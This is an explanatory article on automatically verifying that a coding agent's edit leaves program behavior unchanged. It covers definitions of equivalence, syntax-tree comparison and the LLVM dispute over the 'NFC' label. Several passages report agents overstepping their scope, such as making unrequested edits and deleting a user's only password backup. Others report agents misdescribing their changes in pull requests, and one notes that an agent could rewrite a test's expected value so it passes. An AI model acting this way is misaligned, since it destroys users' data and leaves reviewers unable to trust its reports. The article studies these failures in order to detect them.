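# Checking automatically that a coding agent's edit leaves program behavior unchanged

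## Coding agents and the promise to leave behavior unchanged

A coding agent is a language model that uses tools to read and edit the files of a software project, and it can usually run commands on the same machine. Examples are Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and the open-source OpenHands. Much of the work people give these agents comes with a limit, such as adding comments without changing the code, fixing only the layout, or tidying a file without changing what it does. When the agent finishes, it often reports that it kept to the limit. Someone then has to trust the report, reread every changed line, or find a tool that can check the edit automatically.

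An automatic check would have to confirm that the edit is a behavior-preserving change. After such a change, the program does the same as before for a stated set of inputs and a stated set of observed effects, such as return values, printed output, errors and files written.

Source code is the text in which people, and now agents, write programs. A project's files and their history make up a repository. Each recorded step in that history is a commit, a set of edits with a short message from the author describing them. A diff shows the edits line by line, with a minus sign before each removed line and a plus sign before each added one. On sites such as GitHub, a contributor opens a pull request to ask a project's maintainers to merge commits into the shared code. The pull request includes the commits and a written description.

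Before a computer can run source code, a parser has to work out the code's structure and represent it as a syntax tree. The tree for `a + b * 2` has an addition at the top, with `a` on one side and the multiplication on the other. Syntax trees normally omit comments (notes for human readers) and most layout. A compiler then translates the code into instructions that a processor or an interpreter can carry out. A test suite is a collection of small programs that call the code with chosen inputs and compare the results with the expected ones.

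### Five claims about one function

The limits that people set for agents range from narrow to wide. A small Python function is enough to show them all:

```python
def total(prices, discount=0):
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        s = s + p
    return s - discount
```

It adds up a list of prices and subtracts a discount, which is zero unless the caller supplies one.

"Comments only" is the narrowest claim. In a diff, such an edit looks like this:

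```diff
 def total(prices, discount=0):
+    # The discount comes off once, after the sum.
     s = 0
```

Python discards the new line before it runs anything.

"Formatting only" allows changes to spaces and line breaks, for instance:

```python
    return (
        s - discount
    )
```

In Python, though, indentation affects what a program does. Indenting the original `return` line four more spaces puts it inside the loop, so the function stops after the first price.

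"Rename only" allows new names for existing things. Here `s` becomes `subtotal`:

```python
def total(prices, discount=0):
    subtotal = 0
    for p in prices:
        subtotal = subtotal + p
    return subtotal - discount
```

Nobody outside the function can tell. A new name for `discount` is riskier, because any other file that contains `total(cart, discount=5)` will now crash.

Refactoring means restructuring code without changing its behavior. Python has a built-in function for sums, so a tidy-minded agent might write:

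```python
def total(prices, discount=0):
    return sum(prices) - discount
```

The widest claim is "no functional change", or NFC, a label on a commit by which its author says that no observable behavior is meant to change. It names no particular kind of edit, and developers disagree about what it covers. All the edits above could carry it, and so could a shortcut for empty orders:

```python
def total(prices, discount=0):
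    if not prices:
        return -discount
    s = 0
    for p in prices:
        s = s + p
    return s - discount
```

Both versions return the same number for an empty list. But if a bug elsewhere passes `None` (Python's "no value") instead of a list, the old version stops with an error, while the new one returns a number.

The `sum` version has a subtler flaw. Given ten prices of 0.1, the loop returns 0.9999999999999999, while `sum` returns 1.0 in Python 3.12 and later because it adds floating-point numbers more accurately. The two versions always agree when prices are stored as integer numbers of cents. Whether this refactoring preserves behavior therefore depends on which inputs the claim covers.

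### How a check can fail

An automatic check takes the old and new versions of a program and accepts or rejects the change. A sound check makes no false accepts, meaning that under its stated assumptions it never accepts a change that alters behavior. A complete check makes no false rejects, meaning that it never rejects a change that preserves behavior.

Two simple checks on `total` show both errors. One accepts an edit only if the old and new syntax trees are identical. The other runs a single test, which checks that `total([2, 3], 1)` equals 4.

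| Edit to `total` | Same behavior? | Identical trees | One test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment added | Yes | Accept | Accept |
| `return` indented into the loop | No | Reject | Reject |
| `s` renamed to `subtotal` | Yes | False reject | Accept |
| `discount` renamed to `rebate` | No, if a caller uses the name | Reject | False accept |
| Loop replaced by `sum` | For whole numbers only | Reject | False accept for decimal fractions |
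| Shortcut for empty orders | No, for `None` | Reject | False accept |

The tree comparison rejects every harmful edit, but it also rejects a harmless renaming and a refactoring that is harmless for a shop that counts only in whole cents. The test catches the one gross error but misses any error its single input doesn't reach.

Soundness and completeness are each easy to achieve alone, since a check that rejects every edit is sound and one that accepts every edit is complete. Alan Turing's 1936 work on the halting problem implies that no algorithm can be both sound and complete for every pair of programs and always finish with an answer. Every practical check therefore gives up at least one of soundness, completeness, a guaranteed answer, or coverage of all programs.

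A verdict also depends on a trusted base: the tools, settings and assumptions that must be right for the verdict to be reliable. For the test above, that includes the Python installation, the command that runs the test and the expected value 4. This matters more when an agent makes the change, because an agent with a command line can usually edit the test file too. If it replaces the 4 with whatever the new code returns, the test passes whether or not the behavior changed.

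### Edits beyond the request

The most detailed figures on how often agents overstep come from *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (Do, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026), and they are easy to misread. The benchmark has 7,427 small tasks from 115 real repositories, in three families. For code generation, the researchers removed the body of a function, kept its header and docstring (the description at the top of a Python function), and asked the agent to fill in the rest. For file management, the agent had to delete a file, find and delete a file that didn't belong, or move a function to a new or existing file. For system interaction, it had to run or test a function.

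The team ran three open-source agent frameworks, OpenHands, smolagents and Agno, each with GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3-Coder-30B. They also ran Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each subtask had 50 to 200 trial instances. To find unwanted edits, a program parsed the files and compared their imports, function headers, docstrings and bodies with those in a reference copy. The team also compared the repository before and after each run to find files that the agent had created, changed or deleted. Only four of the eleven measures, such as whether the agent read the right files, used a language model as judge.

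One headline figure is that agents made unintended changes to a function's "body" in up to 59.33% of cases. This figure is for OpenHands with GPT-5 on the code-generation tasks, where the code is new by design, so the program compared only the docstrings. The changes it counted were therefore the agent's rewrites of the description it was working from. OpenHands rewrote the docstring in 32% of cases when it only had to return the function, 62.5% when it edited the file, and 83.5% when the prompt told it to use the whole repository as context. Claude Code rewrote it in 2.17% of cases.

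The other headline figure comes from smolagents with Qwen3-Coder, which changed surrounding code or imports in up to 21.5% of cases on the same family of tasks. The numbers show agents editing text they should have left alone. None of the nine subtasks asks for comments or docstrings, so the numbers don't measure how often a "comments only" promise fails.

The moving tasks come closer to a promise of unchanged behavior, since a function should stay the same when it is moved. There the program compared the entire function, and OpenHands with GPT-5 altered it in 76% of cases on each of the two moving tasks. Claude Code's rate across all file management tasks was 30%, but half of those tasks only delete files and leave no function to compare, so its rate on moved functions must be near 60%. Agno with Gemini 2.5 Flash had rates of 6% and 8% on the moving tasks, but it failed the tasks themselves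 in 92% and 86% of cases. The measure counts reworded docstrings as well as changed logic, so these percentages are not rates of altered behavior.

Do and colleagues first tried to reduce misbehavior by adding rules to the prompt, including one to leave all other content intact. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, body changes fell only slightly in smolagents (11.94% to 11.72%) and rose in OpenHands (16.89% to 18.56%). Their full system, CODE-KIT, adds five special-purpose tools and uses a second model to pick the rules and tools for each task. One tool replaces the body of a single named function and keeps its docstring. With CODE-KIT, body changes fell to 0.33% in smolagents but only to 10.66% in OpenHands, where the agent could bypass the new tools because it still had its ordinary file editor and command line. Averaged over all eleven measures, misbehavior fell by 52% in smolagents and 32% in OpenHands.

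*Copilot Evaluation Harness* (Agarwal, Jang and colleagues, 2024) includes a documentation task in which GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Code Llama return a function with a docstring inserted, so the model retypes the whole function. The task's two measures check whether the file still parses and whether the docstring is in the right form. As defined, neither compares the retyped code with the original.

### Unneeded edits

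A month after the benchmark, Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026) reached a milder verdict in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* They studied 7,660 runs in which GitHub's Copilot CLI agent, running on one of 18 models including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, had solved its task. The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks in Python projects, and DeepSWE, which has 113 longer tasks in five languages. They split each finished patch into blocks of adjacent changed lines, then undid one block at a time and reran the task's tests. They counted a block as needed if the tests failed without it, and as unneeded if the tests still passed.

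In the average agent patch on SWE-bench Verified, 88.7% of the code blocks were needed by that rule, compared with 86.4% for the human developers who originally solved the same tasks. On DeepSWE, the figures were 79.7% and 78.5%. The agents' patches on SWE-bench Verified still changed a median of 2.33 times as many lines as the developers' patches. Tests made up 61% of the extra edits and documentation made up 13%. Outside test files, the ratio fell to 1.09.

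In an example from the paper, a function `parse_date` crashes on empty text when it should return `None`. The agent's patch contains the fix, a check on the input's type, a line of debug logging and a renamed local variable. The test still passes if any one of the last three is undone, so only the fix counts as needed. The rule doesn't distinguish the harmless renaming from the type check, which may well change what happens on other inputs.

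To separate such cases, the researchers had a language model write small scripts that called the code with and without each unneeded block. Of the 3,559 blocks tested this way, 89% changed behavior, for example by raising or suppressing an error on nearby inputs. This figure matters more than the more favorable average to anyone who has asked for no functional change. Most of the unneeded code wasn't leftover debugging, since only 154 of 3,987 unneeded blocks came from steps in which the agent was exploring or reproducing the problem.

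The comparison between agents and human developers depends on the rule for deciding which blocks are needed. Tests miss some behavior that developers wanted, so the researchers tried a second rule that also counts a block as needed if it has the same effect as the developer's own patch. The developers' score rose to 97.0% and the agents' to 92.5%, so agents went from 2.3 points ahead to 4.5 points behind. This rule favors developers because it uses their patch as the standard. Under a third rule, which counts a block as needed if it changes behavior at all, agents were 0.8 points ahead.

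The two papers don't contradict each other, because Do and colleagues compared the agent's work with text that should have been preserved, while Goel and colleagues compared it with tests that should pass. A rewritten docstring is a violation in the first paper but is excluded from the code figures in the second. Do and colleagues never examined new code, so their results don't capture a needless branch in a newly written function, which Goel and colleagues counted as unneeded. The later study also covers only successful runs and mostly newer models. Because its tasks all call for some change in behavior, it provides little evidence of how often an agent breaks a promise to make none.

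In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) classified the excess changes in 530 repairs from five frontier models. All the repairs passed their tests but changed far more than the bug required. In 64.2% of them, the model had added broad validation, checks or fallbacks, much like the shortcut for empty orders in `total`. In 34.7%, it had changed outputs, side effects or the data that the function modifies. The sample included only heavily over-edited repairs, so both rates are presumably lower among all repairs.

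### What agents report about their changes

An agent's review of its own work is a weak safeguard. Goel and colleagues had models justify every part of their final diff and remove what they couldn't justify. The models found 35.5% of the unneeded code, and about a third of the code they removed was needed.

The descriptions that agents attach to pull requests have had a test of their own. Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, scored 23,247 pull requests from five agents. The score combines three signals:

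- whether the length of the description fits the size of the change (30%)
- whether the kinds of file it mentions are among those the agent modified (40%)
- whether the wording fits the type of task (30%)

Pull requests with a total below 0.61 out of 1 counted as serious mismatches. There were 406 of them, or 1.7% of all pull requests. The rate ranged from 0.4% for Devin to 8.7% for GitHub Copilot. Among refactorings it was 3.5% (54 of 1,553), about twice the overall rate.

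Two annotators then classified 432 pull requests with a partial or complete mismatch. In 45.4%, the description listed changes that the diff did not contain. In 22.0% it left out significant changes, and in 18.8% it was boilerplate or a placeholder. Among refactorings, the most common fault was omitting significant changes, at 40.5%. For someone relying on a "refactoring only" label, an omitted change is worse than a listed change that isn't in the diff, because only the omitted one can break the program.

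The 1.7% figure is rough, because in a validation sample of 600 pull requests the score missed 45% of the mismatches that annotators had found, and about a quarter of its alarms were false. More importantly, none of its three signals involves the program's logic. A pull request titled "Refactor `total`" that also adds the shortcut for empty orders could still score well.

People also write inaccurate descriptions. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (Ogenrwot and Businge, 2026) compared 24,014 merged pull requests from agents with 5,081 from humans and measured how closely each description resembled its diff. Agents' descriptions were slightly more similar to their diffs, averaging 0.936 against 0.929 on one of the four measures. So agents don't seem to describe their changes worse than humans do, at least in work that maintainers accepted. However, a description can closely resemble the diff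 and still be wrong in saying that behavior didn't change.

### Actions outside the requested scope

Some of what an agent does never appears in a diff. In *Overeager Coding Agents*, Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied cases where an agent given a harmless request did more than the user had authorized. They counted an action as overeager if it fell outside the user's explicit or implied permission and either changed something or read sensitive data. In one scenario, a user asks the agent to tidy a folder that contains junk files and the only backup of a set of passwords. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 deleted everything, including the backup. Projects normally keep such files out of the repository, so a check that compares two versions of the code would have missed the deletion.

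Across 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs, agents overstepped in 0.2% to 27.7% of runs, depending on the agent and the model. The agent software mattered more than the model. Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 1.1% of runs inside OpenHands, which tends to stop and ask, and in 27.7% inside Claude Code with its permission prompts switched off. The researchers designed every scenario to tempt the agent to overstep, so these rates don't measure how often agents do so in everyday use.

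Agents overstepped less often when the prompt stated the permitted scope. In 76 paired scenarios, Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 overstepped in 3.9% of runs when the prompt stated the scope explicitly and in 15.8% when it didn't. The effect was weaker in the broader set of scenarios. For another model, GLM-4.6, the reduction was 17.1 percentage points in the paired scenarios and 2.6 in the broader set.

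Outdated instructions can also lead an agent to change a program's behavior. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) describes projects whose AGENTS.md, a file of standing instructions for agents, no longer matched the code. Codex CLI rewrote existing code to fit the outdated file in 20 of 80 runs, and the project's original tests then failed in 17 of those 20. Adding one sentence that got agents to follow the existing code instead eliminated the rewrites. Claude Code made no such rewrites with or without the added sentence.

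A more systematic way to state limits is to list which files the agent may edit, may only read, must edit or must leave alone. *Toward Bounding Coding-Agent Autonomy in Software Maintenance* (Eun, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested generated lists of this kind on 40 maintenance tasks in a company's code, running the same Codex-based agent once with the list and once without. With the list, edits outside the expected files fell from 56 to 22, and fully acceptable patches rose from 9 to 18. The list was only advice, so the agent could still edit protected files.

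## What counts as behavior

A list of protected files settles where an agent may edit. To settle what an edit may do to the program, people need an exact meaning for "the same behavior". William Opdyke's early definition of refactoring required the same inputs to give the same outputs before and after the change, as *On Preserving the Behavior in Software Refactoring* (2021) recounts. A more general definition leaves two things open:

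> Programs P and P′ are equivalent for a set of inputs I and an observation O if O(P, i) = O(P′, i) for every i in I.

O(P, i) is whatever an observer records when P runs on input i. The question has no answer until someone chooses both I and O. For the `sum` version of `total`, the answer depended on I.

The choice of O matters just as much. Suppose I contains lists of whole numbers and `None`. The check misses each edit below until the observation includes the item on its left.

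| Added to the observation | Edit to `total` that now counts as a change |
|---|---|
| Return value | Indenting `return` into the loop |
| Type of exception | Raising `ValueError` for `None`, where the old code raised `TypeError` |
| Printed output | Adding `print(s)` before `return` |
| State outside the function, except logs | Adding `prices.clear()` after the loop, which empties the caller's list |
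| Log entries | Adding `logging.info(s)` before `return` |
| Line numbers in error reports | Adding a comment above the loop, so that `total(None)` fails on line 4 instead of line 3 |
| Time and memory | Writing `for p in list(prices):`, which copies the list first |

If the check records line numbers, even adding a comment counts as a change in behavior. A program's running time is rarely exactly the same twice, so an unedited program would usually fail an exact comparison with itself. A check that includes running time has to allow a margin or instead record something that varies less, such as which instructions the processor executes.

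A program that never finishes has no result to compare, and researchers disagree on how to treat this case. In *Partial Contracts Suffice* (2026), "full equivalence" means that both versions finish on the same inputs with the same results, and "partial equivalence" requires agreement only where the old version finishes. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions with multiple calls (long version)* (2022) uses "partial equivalence" for a weaker condition, which requires the same results only where both versions finish. If an edit makes `total` loop forever on an input where it used to finish, it fails the 2026 definition of partial equivalence but can pass the 2022 one. The 2026 paper also defines conditional equivalence, which suits a bug fix better than a refactoring because it requires agreement only where the old version was already correct.

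### Choosing the observer

Some tools let the user pick what to compare. *PEQcheck* (2021) takes a set of output variables and checks whether both versions leave the same values in them. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (Gheyi, Melo and colleagues, 2026) defines behavior as what client code can observe when it calls a program's public methods: return values, printed output, exceptions and externally visible state. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (Oliveira, Ribeiro and Gheyi, 2026) adds timing and synchronization, which is how parallel parts of a program wait for each other.

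For coding agents, the observer is often just a test suite. In the refactoring tasks of *SWE Atlas* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents, the behavior check passes if no relevant existing test starts to fail, the task's hidden tests pass, and the agent hasn't modified any test files. Each task has 18 tests on average. In the definition, I is then the few inputs those tests use, and O is whatever the test writers chose to compare.

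Compilers use a different and very short list. The C++ draft standard, under *General principles*, defines observable behavior as data written to files, the order of prompts and input on interactive devices, and accesses to "volatile" memory, which programmers use for things like hardware registers. A compiler may change anything else about the program, including its running time and memory use, as long as this observable behavior stays the same.

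A definition of behavior that leaves nothing out can be too strict. *Towards Verified Code Reasoning by LLMs* (2025) gives the classic definition of observational equivalence, in which two programs are equivalent if no larger program can tell them apart. A Python program can look up the names of another function's local variables, so renaming `s` to `subtotal` would count as a change in behavior if the definition were taken literally. Gheyi and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests by excluding reflection, the features that let code inspect other code.

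### Hard cases

Code that handles secrets can leak them through its running time. Suppose a C function must return `x` if a secret bit is 1 and `y` if it is 0. The obvious version branches on the secret:

```c
if (bit) return x; else return y;
```

The careful version first builds a mask, which is all ones or all zeros depending on the bit, and then always carries out the same arithmetic:

```c
return (x & mask) | (y & ~mask);
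```

Two versions of a function can return the same value for every input even if only one has a running time that depends on a secret bit. If an agent replaces the other version with that one to simplify the code, the edit will pass any comparison of return values, but an attacker who can measure running time precisely may then be able to recover the bit.

Compilers sometimes make the same swap. In *Breaking Bad*, Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024) ran 44,604 experiments on eight cryptographic libraries, compiled with many versions and settings of two common compilers, GCC and LLVM. They ran each routine with different secret keys and compared the sequence of branches and memory addresses, which varies less from run to run than timing does. They found secret-dependent operations even in libraries whose source code had been formally proven to contain none. In *Introducing constant-time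 support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025), the security company Trail of Bits proposed a special operation that the compiler must translate without branches, which in effect adds constant time to the behavior that the compiler has to preserve.

Whether a changed exception matters depends on the code that catches it. If the new exception type is a subtype of the old one, callers that catch the old type will still catch it, but code that compares the exact type will break, as will code that searches the message for a phrase the edit removed. Oliveira and colleagues therefore told their model to treat a change in either type or message as a possible change in behavior. An edit can also introduce an exception where there was none. Gheyi and colleagues describe a bug in the "extract method" command of IntelliJ IDEA, a Java editor, which moves a piece of code into its own function.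 The original program read the first item of an array only if a condition held. The refactored program read the item before checking the condition, so it crashed on an empty array where the original had printed "ok".

A hash table stores items at positions that it computes from their keys, so the order in which it lists them is a side effect of that computation. Java's documentation doesn't guarantee this order, but it stays the same for years, and tests come to rely on it by accident. *Hash ordering and Hyrum's Law* is named partly after the Google engineer Hyrum Wright, who observed that with enough users, "all observable behaviors of your system will be depended on by somebody". The post describes how the developers of JUnit, Java's main testing tool, responded by fixing the order in which tests run and making it official. Kurt Kluever and Martin Buchholz instead randomized the order of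 hash tables from one run to the next in the Java installation that their colleagues used, so that nobody could depend on it.

When the order is random, O(P, i) is a set of possible results rather than a single one. Researchers then usually replace equivalence with refinement. *Denotation-based Compositional Compiler Verification* (2024) describes refinement as requiring every behavior of the new program to be a possible behavior of the old one. A version that always lists items alphabetically refines one that could list them in any order. The reverse change isn't a refinement, because callers may by then rely on alphabetical order.

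Floating-point results can depend on the order of operations. In Python, `(0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3` gives 0.6000000000000001, while `0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3)` gives 0.6. Many teams allow a small tolerance for such differences, but these can add up over several edits. If the limit is 0.01 and each edit is compared only with the previous version, three edits that each raise the result by 0.008 all pass, even though together they raise it by 0.024. Comparing each edit with a fixed reference version avoids this drift.

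Undefined behavior in C has a similar one-way character. The language gives no meaning to some operations, such as adding 1 to the largest signed integer, and a compiler may assume that they never happen. It can therefore replace the test `x + 1 > x` with "true". For this reason, *LLVM Translation Validation Automated with Large Language Models and Lean* (2026) defines correctness as refinement:

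- Where the old function returns a well-defined value, the new one must return the same value.
- Where the old function returns an ill-defined value, as after an overflow, the new one may return anything.
- In neither case may the new function perform an operation that is immediately undefined.

If there is no undefined behavior, this check is ordinary equivalence. The check accepts an edit that defines the result of a previously undefined overflow and rejects an edit that makes a defined overflow undefined.

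The verdict can also depend on the compilation stage at which a tool compares the programs. *C-to-Rust Translation Validation at the LLVM IR Level via AI-Assisted Refinement Proof* (2026) compares programs in LLVM's intermediate representation (IR), a form between source code and machine instructions. The C compiler may already have picked a definite result for an undefined operation by then. A translation that is correct for the C source can then fail the comparison because it doesn't reproduce that result.

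A renamed function is harmless if every caller uses the new name. Gheyi and colleagues had their model ignore methods that don't exist in both versions, so a renamed public method isn't compared. Oliveira and colleagues had theirs assume that someone has updated the callers outside the diff. Both rules make sense when all of a program's callers are in one repository, but they fail for a library that other companies use. That situation set off a long argument among LLVM's developers.

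### The LLVM dispute over "no functional change"

LLVM includes programs, such as the C compiler Clang, and libraries that other companies use to build their own tools. Sean Silva (2014), in *[llvm] r217292*, added "NFC", short for no functional change, to the project's glossary to label "a pure refactoring/cleanup". Another developer, Chad Rosier, asked whether to add NFCI, for "no functional change intended". Silva replied that "intended" was implicit, as it was in every commit message.

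In June 2021, Luke Drummond (2021), in *"[NFC]" Abuse*, complained to the LLVM mailing list about commits marked NFC ("no functional change"). Drummond maintained software built on LLVM at Codeplay, and twice in a week had traced crashes or failed builds to such commits. He wanted to restrict the label to edits like renaming a local variable, rewording a comment or running the formatter. Asked for examples, he named three commits. One had changed the format of the IR and caused crashes, one had changed the order of a public function's parameters, and one was an apparent follow-up to the first that someone had reverted that morning. Among about 130 NFC commits since the start of the month, he also found one that removed a command-line option and one that changed the return type of a public function.

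David Blaikie, a longtime LLVM developer, answered that the label is about intent. By marking a commit NFC, the author promises only that any observable change would be a bug, so a later crash doesn't prove the label was wrong. Blaikie's rule was that a commit isn't NFC if it requires changing an existing test, or if someone could write a test whose expected result it would change. He conceded that the IR commit had broken this rule and that he should have caught it in review. He also agreed that removing a command-line option shouldn't count as NFC. But he called changes like the reordered parameters the "bread and butter" of NFC work, since the author had updated every caller inside LLVM.

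The participants disagreed about changes to the API, the set of functions and types through which other code uses a library. Nikita Popov pointed out that nearly everything in LLVM is part of its public API, so almost any cleanup affects it. Mehdi Amini said he would use NFC for replacing three true-or-false parameters with one structure. Chris Lattner, who founded LLVM, said that the label describes the compiler's behavior, not its API, and that it encourages people to break large changes into small refactorings, though he agreed with Drummond about the IR. James Henderson gave the most exact version of the position that NFC describes behavior, specifying I and O in the definition of equivalence: a change is NFC if and only if every official LLVM program produces exactly the same output as before on any input.

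On the other side, Fangrui Song counted any change to an external function as functional, and John McCall wanted NFC to cover only internal details. In Drummond's strongest example, a function's two parameters, a number and a yes-or-no value, swap places. C++ silently converts one type into the other, so an outside caller's code still compiles but does the wrong thing. David Jones, who described himself as an outsider, would accept an API change as NFC only if it stopped old code from compiling, because then the problem is at least obvious.

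Joerg Sonnenberger proposed the strictest rule, which was to label a change NFC only if it was trivial to prove that behavior stayed the same, and to omit the label in case of doubt. Blaikie disagreed strongly. He argued that reviewers expect a commit without the label to change behavior and include a test, so the project would need a second label for refactorings that nobody had proved harmless. Developers would then disagree about which edits were trivial enough for the NFC label.

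Christian Kühnel suggested automatically building outside projects against each new version of LLVM to catch breakages early. Michael Kruse objected that this would give the selected projects too much power over LLVM's development. Amini eventually suspected that the two camps had irreconcilable purposes. Drummond wanted a signal for people hunting bugs in outside products, while Amini used the NFC (no functional change) label to tell reviewers inside the project that no tests would change. Drummond had offered to document the rule but gave up for lack of consensus, and McCall and Blaikie eventually agreed that they used the label differently. LLVM's developer policy still calls for contributors to state, usually by writing NFC, that they don't intend a formatting commit to change functionality.

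### Intentions and verified properties

On Blaikie's reading, "NFC" describes the author's intention, so it remains true even if the program crashes the next day. A verified property relates two programs, for a given I and O and a given trusted base, and whether it holds doesn't depend on what anyone intended. An agent that ends its work with "no functional change" has only stated an intention. The statement is still useful because it identifies the property that a reviewer or a merge gate (an automatic check that a change must pass before it enters the shared code) needs to verify.

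In the LLVM dispute, a short script could have flagged the IR commit, because Blaikie's rule of thumb that an NFC commit shouldn't touch both production code and tests needs no judgment to apply. A script that runs only LLVM's own tests could not have flagged the reordered parameters, because the damage was in code that LLVM's observer doesn't cover. Sonnenberger's rule also becomes more practical if a tool decides what is trivial. If the two syntax trees must be identical, for example, there is nothing to argue about. Blaikie would still need his label for all the refactorings that the tool can't confirm.

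### Why no program can decide equivalence

Turing's work on the halting problem rules out a tool that always answers correctly whether two programs are equivalent. To see why, suppose someone had written one. Take any program `a` that only calculates, without printing or crashing, and any input `i`, and build two functions:

```python
def old(prices):
    return 0

def new(prices):
    a(i)
    return 0
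```

If `a` stops on `i`, both functions return 0 for every list, so they are equivalent. If `a` runs forever, `new` never returns, so they are not equivalent. We could therefore use the tool's answer to tell whether any given program stops on any given input. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve. Ignoring inputs on which one version never finishes doesn't help. If the last line of `new` were `return 1`, the two functions would be equivalent in this weaker sense only if `a` never stops on `i`.

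Henry Gordon Rice proved a far more general result, now called Rice's theorem, in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. If a property depends only on what a program does, and some programs have it while others don't, then no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has that property. Doing the same as today's `total` is such a property, so the task remains impossible even if the old version never changes. The theorem doesn't cover questions about a program's text, such as whether it contains an `if`.

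The theorem rules out a method that works for every pair of programs, but a tool can still decide whether many pairs are equivalent. *Regression verification of unbalanced recursive functions* notes that researchers consider it easier in practice to prove closely related versions equivalent than to prove a single program correct, and an agent's edit usually leaves most of a program unchanged.

There are three ways round the theorem:

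- **Demand something stricter than equivalence.** A tool can always decide whether two syntax trees are identical, because trees are finite. The price is false rejects.
- **Limit the programs or the inputs.** If an order has at most three items, each costing 0 to 99 cents, and there is no discount, `total` has 1,010,101 possible inputs, and a computer can run both versions on all of them. For larger ranges, a tool needs a logical proof.
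- **Sample.** A tool can run both versions on some of the inputs. As *Test-Driven Approaches to Software Engineering with Large Language Models* (2026) points out, a difference refutes equivalence, but finding none is only evidence about the behavior that the tests covered.

### From identical text to identical behavior

The table lists the stricter relations roughly in order, starting with the strictest. Each relation accepts every edit that the ones above it accept, plus edits like the one shown. Tokens are the names, numbers and symbols that a parser first splits the code into, leaving out comments.

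| Relation between old and new | Edit to `total` that it newly accepts |
|---|---|
| Same text | None |
| Same tokens | Adding a comment, or spaces within a line |
| Same tree | Writing `return (s - discount)` |
| Same compiled output, ignoring source positions | Writing `s = 1 - 1` for `s = 0`, since Python works out the constant in advance |
| Same observed behavior | Replacing the loop with `sum`, for whole cents |

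A program can decide the first four relations for any two files that compile, but Rice's theorem applies to the last. The choice of observer also matters mainly for the last. If the compiled instructions are identical and run in the same environment, return values, exceptions and output will match, and time and memory will vary no more than they did before. Comparing the compiled code would therefore show that an agent had put the secret-dependent branch back into the machine code, which a test of return values would miss.

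The order fails when something depends on parts of the text that the looser relations ignore. In C, `__LINE__` stands for the current line number, so adding a comment line above it changes the output of a program that prints it, even though the tokens stay the same. Python stores source positions in its compiled files for use in error reports, so a byte-for-byte comparison of those files can reject an edit that leaves the tree unchanged. Some comments are also instructions to other tools. A check that relies on the order therefore has to explicitly exclude line numbers from the observation and establish that nothing reads the comments.

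## Comparing syntax trees to verify "comments only"

Python's parser discards comments, so adding one leaves a file's syntax tree as it was. A check for the promise "comments only" can therefore parse the old and new versions and compare the trees. For a change to a whole repository, the procedure is:

1. List every file that differs between the two versions. Reject the change if it adds, deletes or renames a file, or alters a file's permissions.
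2. Reject the change if any file on the list isn't source code that the check can parse. All other files must stay identical byte for byte.
3. Parse both versions of each listed file with the language's own parser. Reject the change if either version fails to parse.
4. Drop the line and column numbers from both trees.
5. Compare the trees node by node from the top. Two nodes match if they have the same type and the same fields, with equal names and constants and lists of equal length. Reject the change at the first mismatch.

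Step 1 is strict about new files because even one containing only a comment can break a program. Suppose an agent adds such a file, named `random.py`, next to a script that uses Python's standard `random` module. Python will import the new file instead, and the script will crash.

In Python, steps 3 to 5 take a few lines:

```python
import ast

def same_tree(old, new):    # file contents, as bytes
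    try:
        return ast.dump(ast.parse(old)) == ast.dump(ast.parse(new))
    except Exception:
        return False
```

`ast.parse` uses the same parser that Python uses to run programs. `ast.dump` writes the tree out as text and, according to Python's documentation, omits line and column numbers by default. Python 3.14 added `ast.compare`, which compares two trees directly. Taskaya and Hylton, in *gh-60191*, wrote it so that two constants match only if they have the same type and equal values, because Python treats `1`, `1.0` and `True` as equal. Without that rule, changing `discount=0` to `discount=0.0` in the `total` function would pass the comparison, although `total([2, 3])` would then return 5.0 instead of 5.

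### Three edits to one function

Adding the comment `# The discount comes off once, after the sum.` above the loop in `total` leaves the tree unchanged, so the check accepts it. In both versions, the last statement looks like this, slightly simplified:

```
Return(BinOp(left=Name('s'), op=Sub(), right=Name('discount')))
```

The next edit changes an operator beside a new comment:

```diff
-    return s - discount
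+    return s + discount  # Apply the discount last.
```

A reviewer skimming a long diff of comments could miss this. In the tree, `Sub()` has become `Add()`, so the check rejects the change.

The last edit adds a docstring:

```diff
 def total(prices, discount=0):
+    """Add up the prices and subtract the discount."""
     s = 0
```

The function's body now starts with an extra node that holds the text, so the check rejects this edit too. Although people read a docstring as a kind of comment, Python stores it as a value that the program can read while it runs.

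Python compiles programs from their syntax trees. If two trees are identical, the same version of Python will produce the same instructions from them, apart from the stored line numbers. As long as nothing reads the comments or line numbers, the program will then behave the same for every input, which no test suite can establish. Matching trees don't prove that the agent changed only comments, because an edit that also reformatted the whole file would pass.

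Aunt Bertha's tool *ASTdiff* (2018) finds the files that changed between two commits and compares their Python trees. It returns 0 if they all match and 1 otherwise, so a merge gate can use it directly. The comparison is one short recursive function, so users can easily audit the code they have to trust. For Go, xaionaro-go publishes `safechange`, which addresses a common problem in code review where a reviewer approves a change and suggests one more comment, but adding the comment cancels the approval. If the tool finds the two versions equivalent, nobody needs to review the change again.

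### Docstrings

*PEP 257* (Goodger and van Rossum, 2001) defines a docstring as a string that is the first statement in a module, class or function. Python stores it in the object's `__doc__` attribute. *PEP 257* recommends that a script's docstring also work as the usage message the script prints when run with the wrong arguments. If a script follows this advice, rewording its docstring changes its output.

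Some programs depend on docstrings even more. The `docopt` library reads a script's command-line options from its usage message, so deleting an option from the message also removes it from the program. Python's `doctest` module runs the examples in docstrings as tests. By default, OpenAI's Agents SDK uses a function's docstring to describe the function to the language model, so rewording the docstring can change when the model calls the function.

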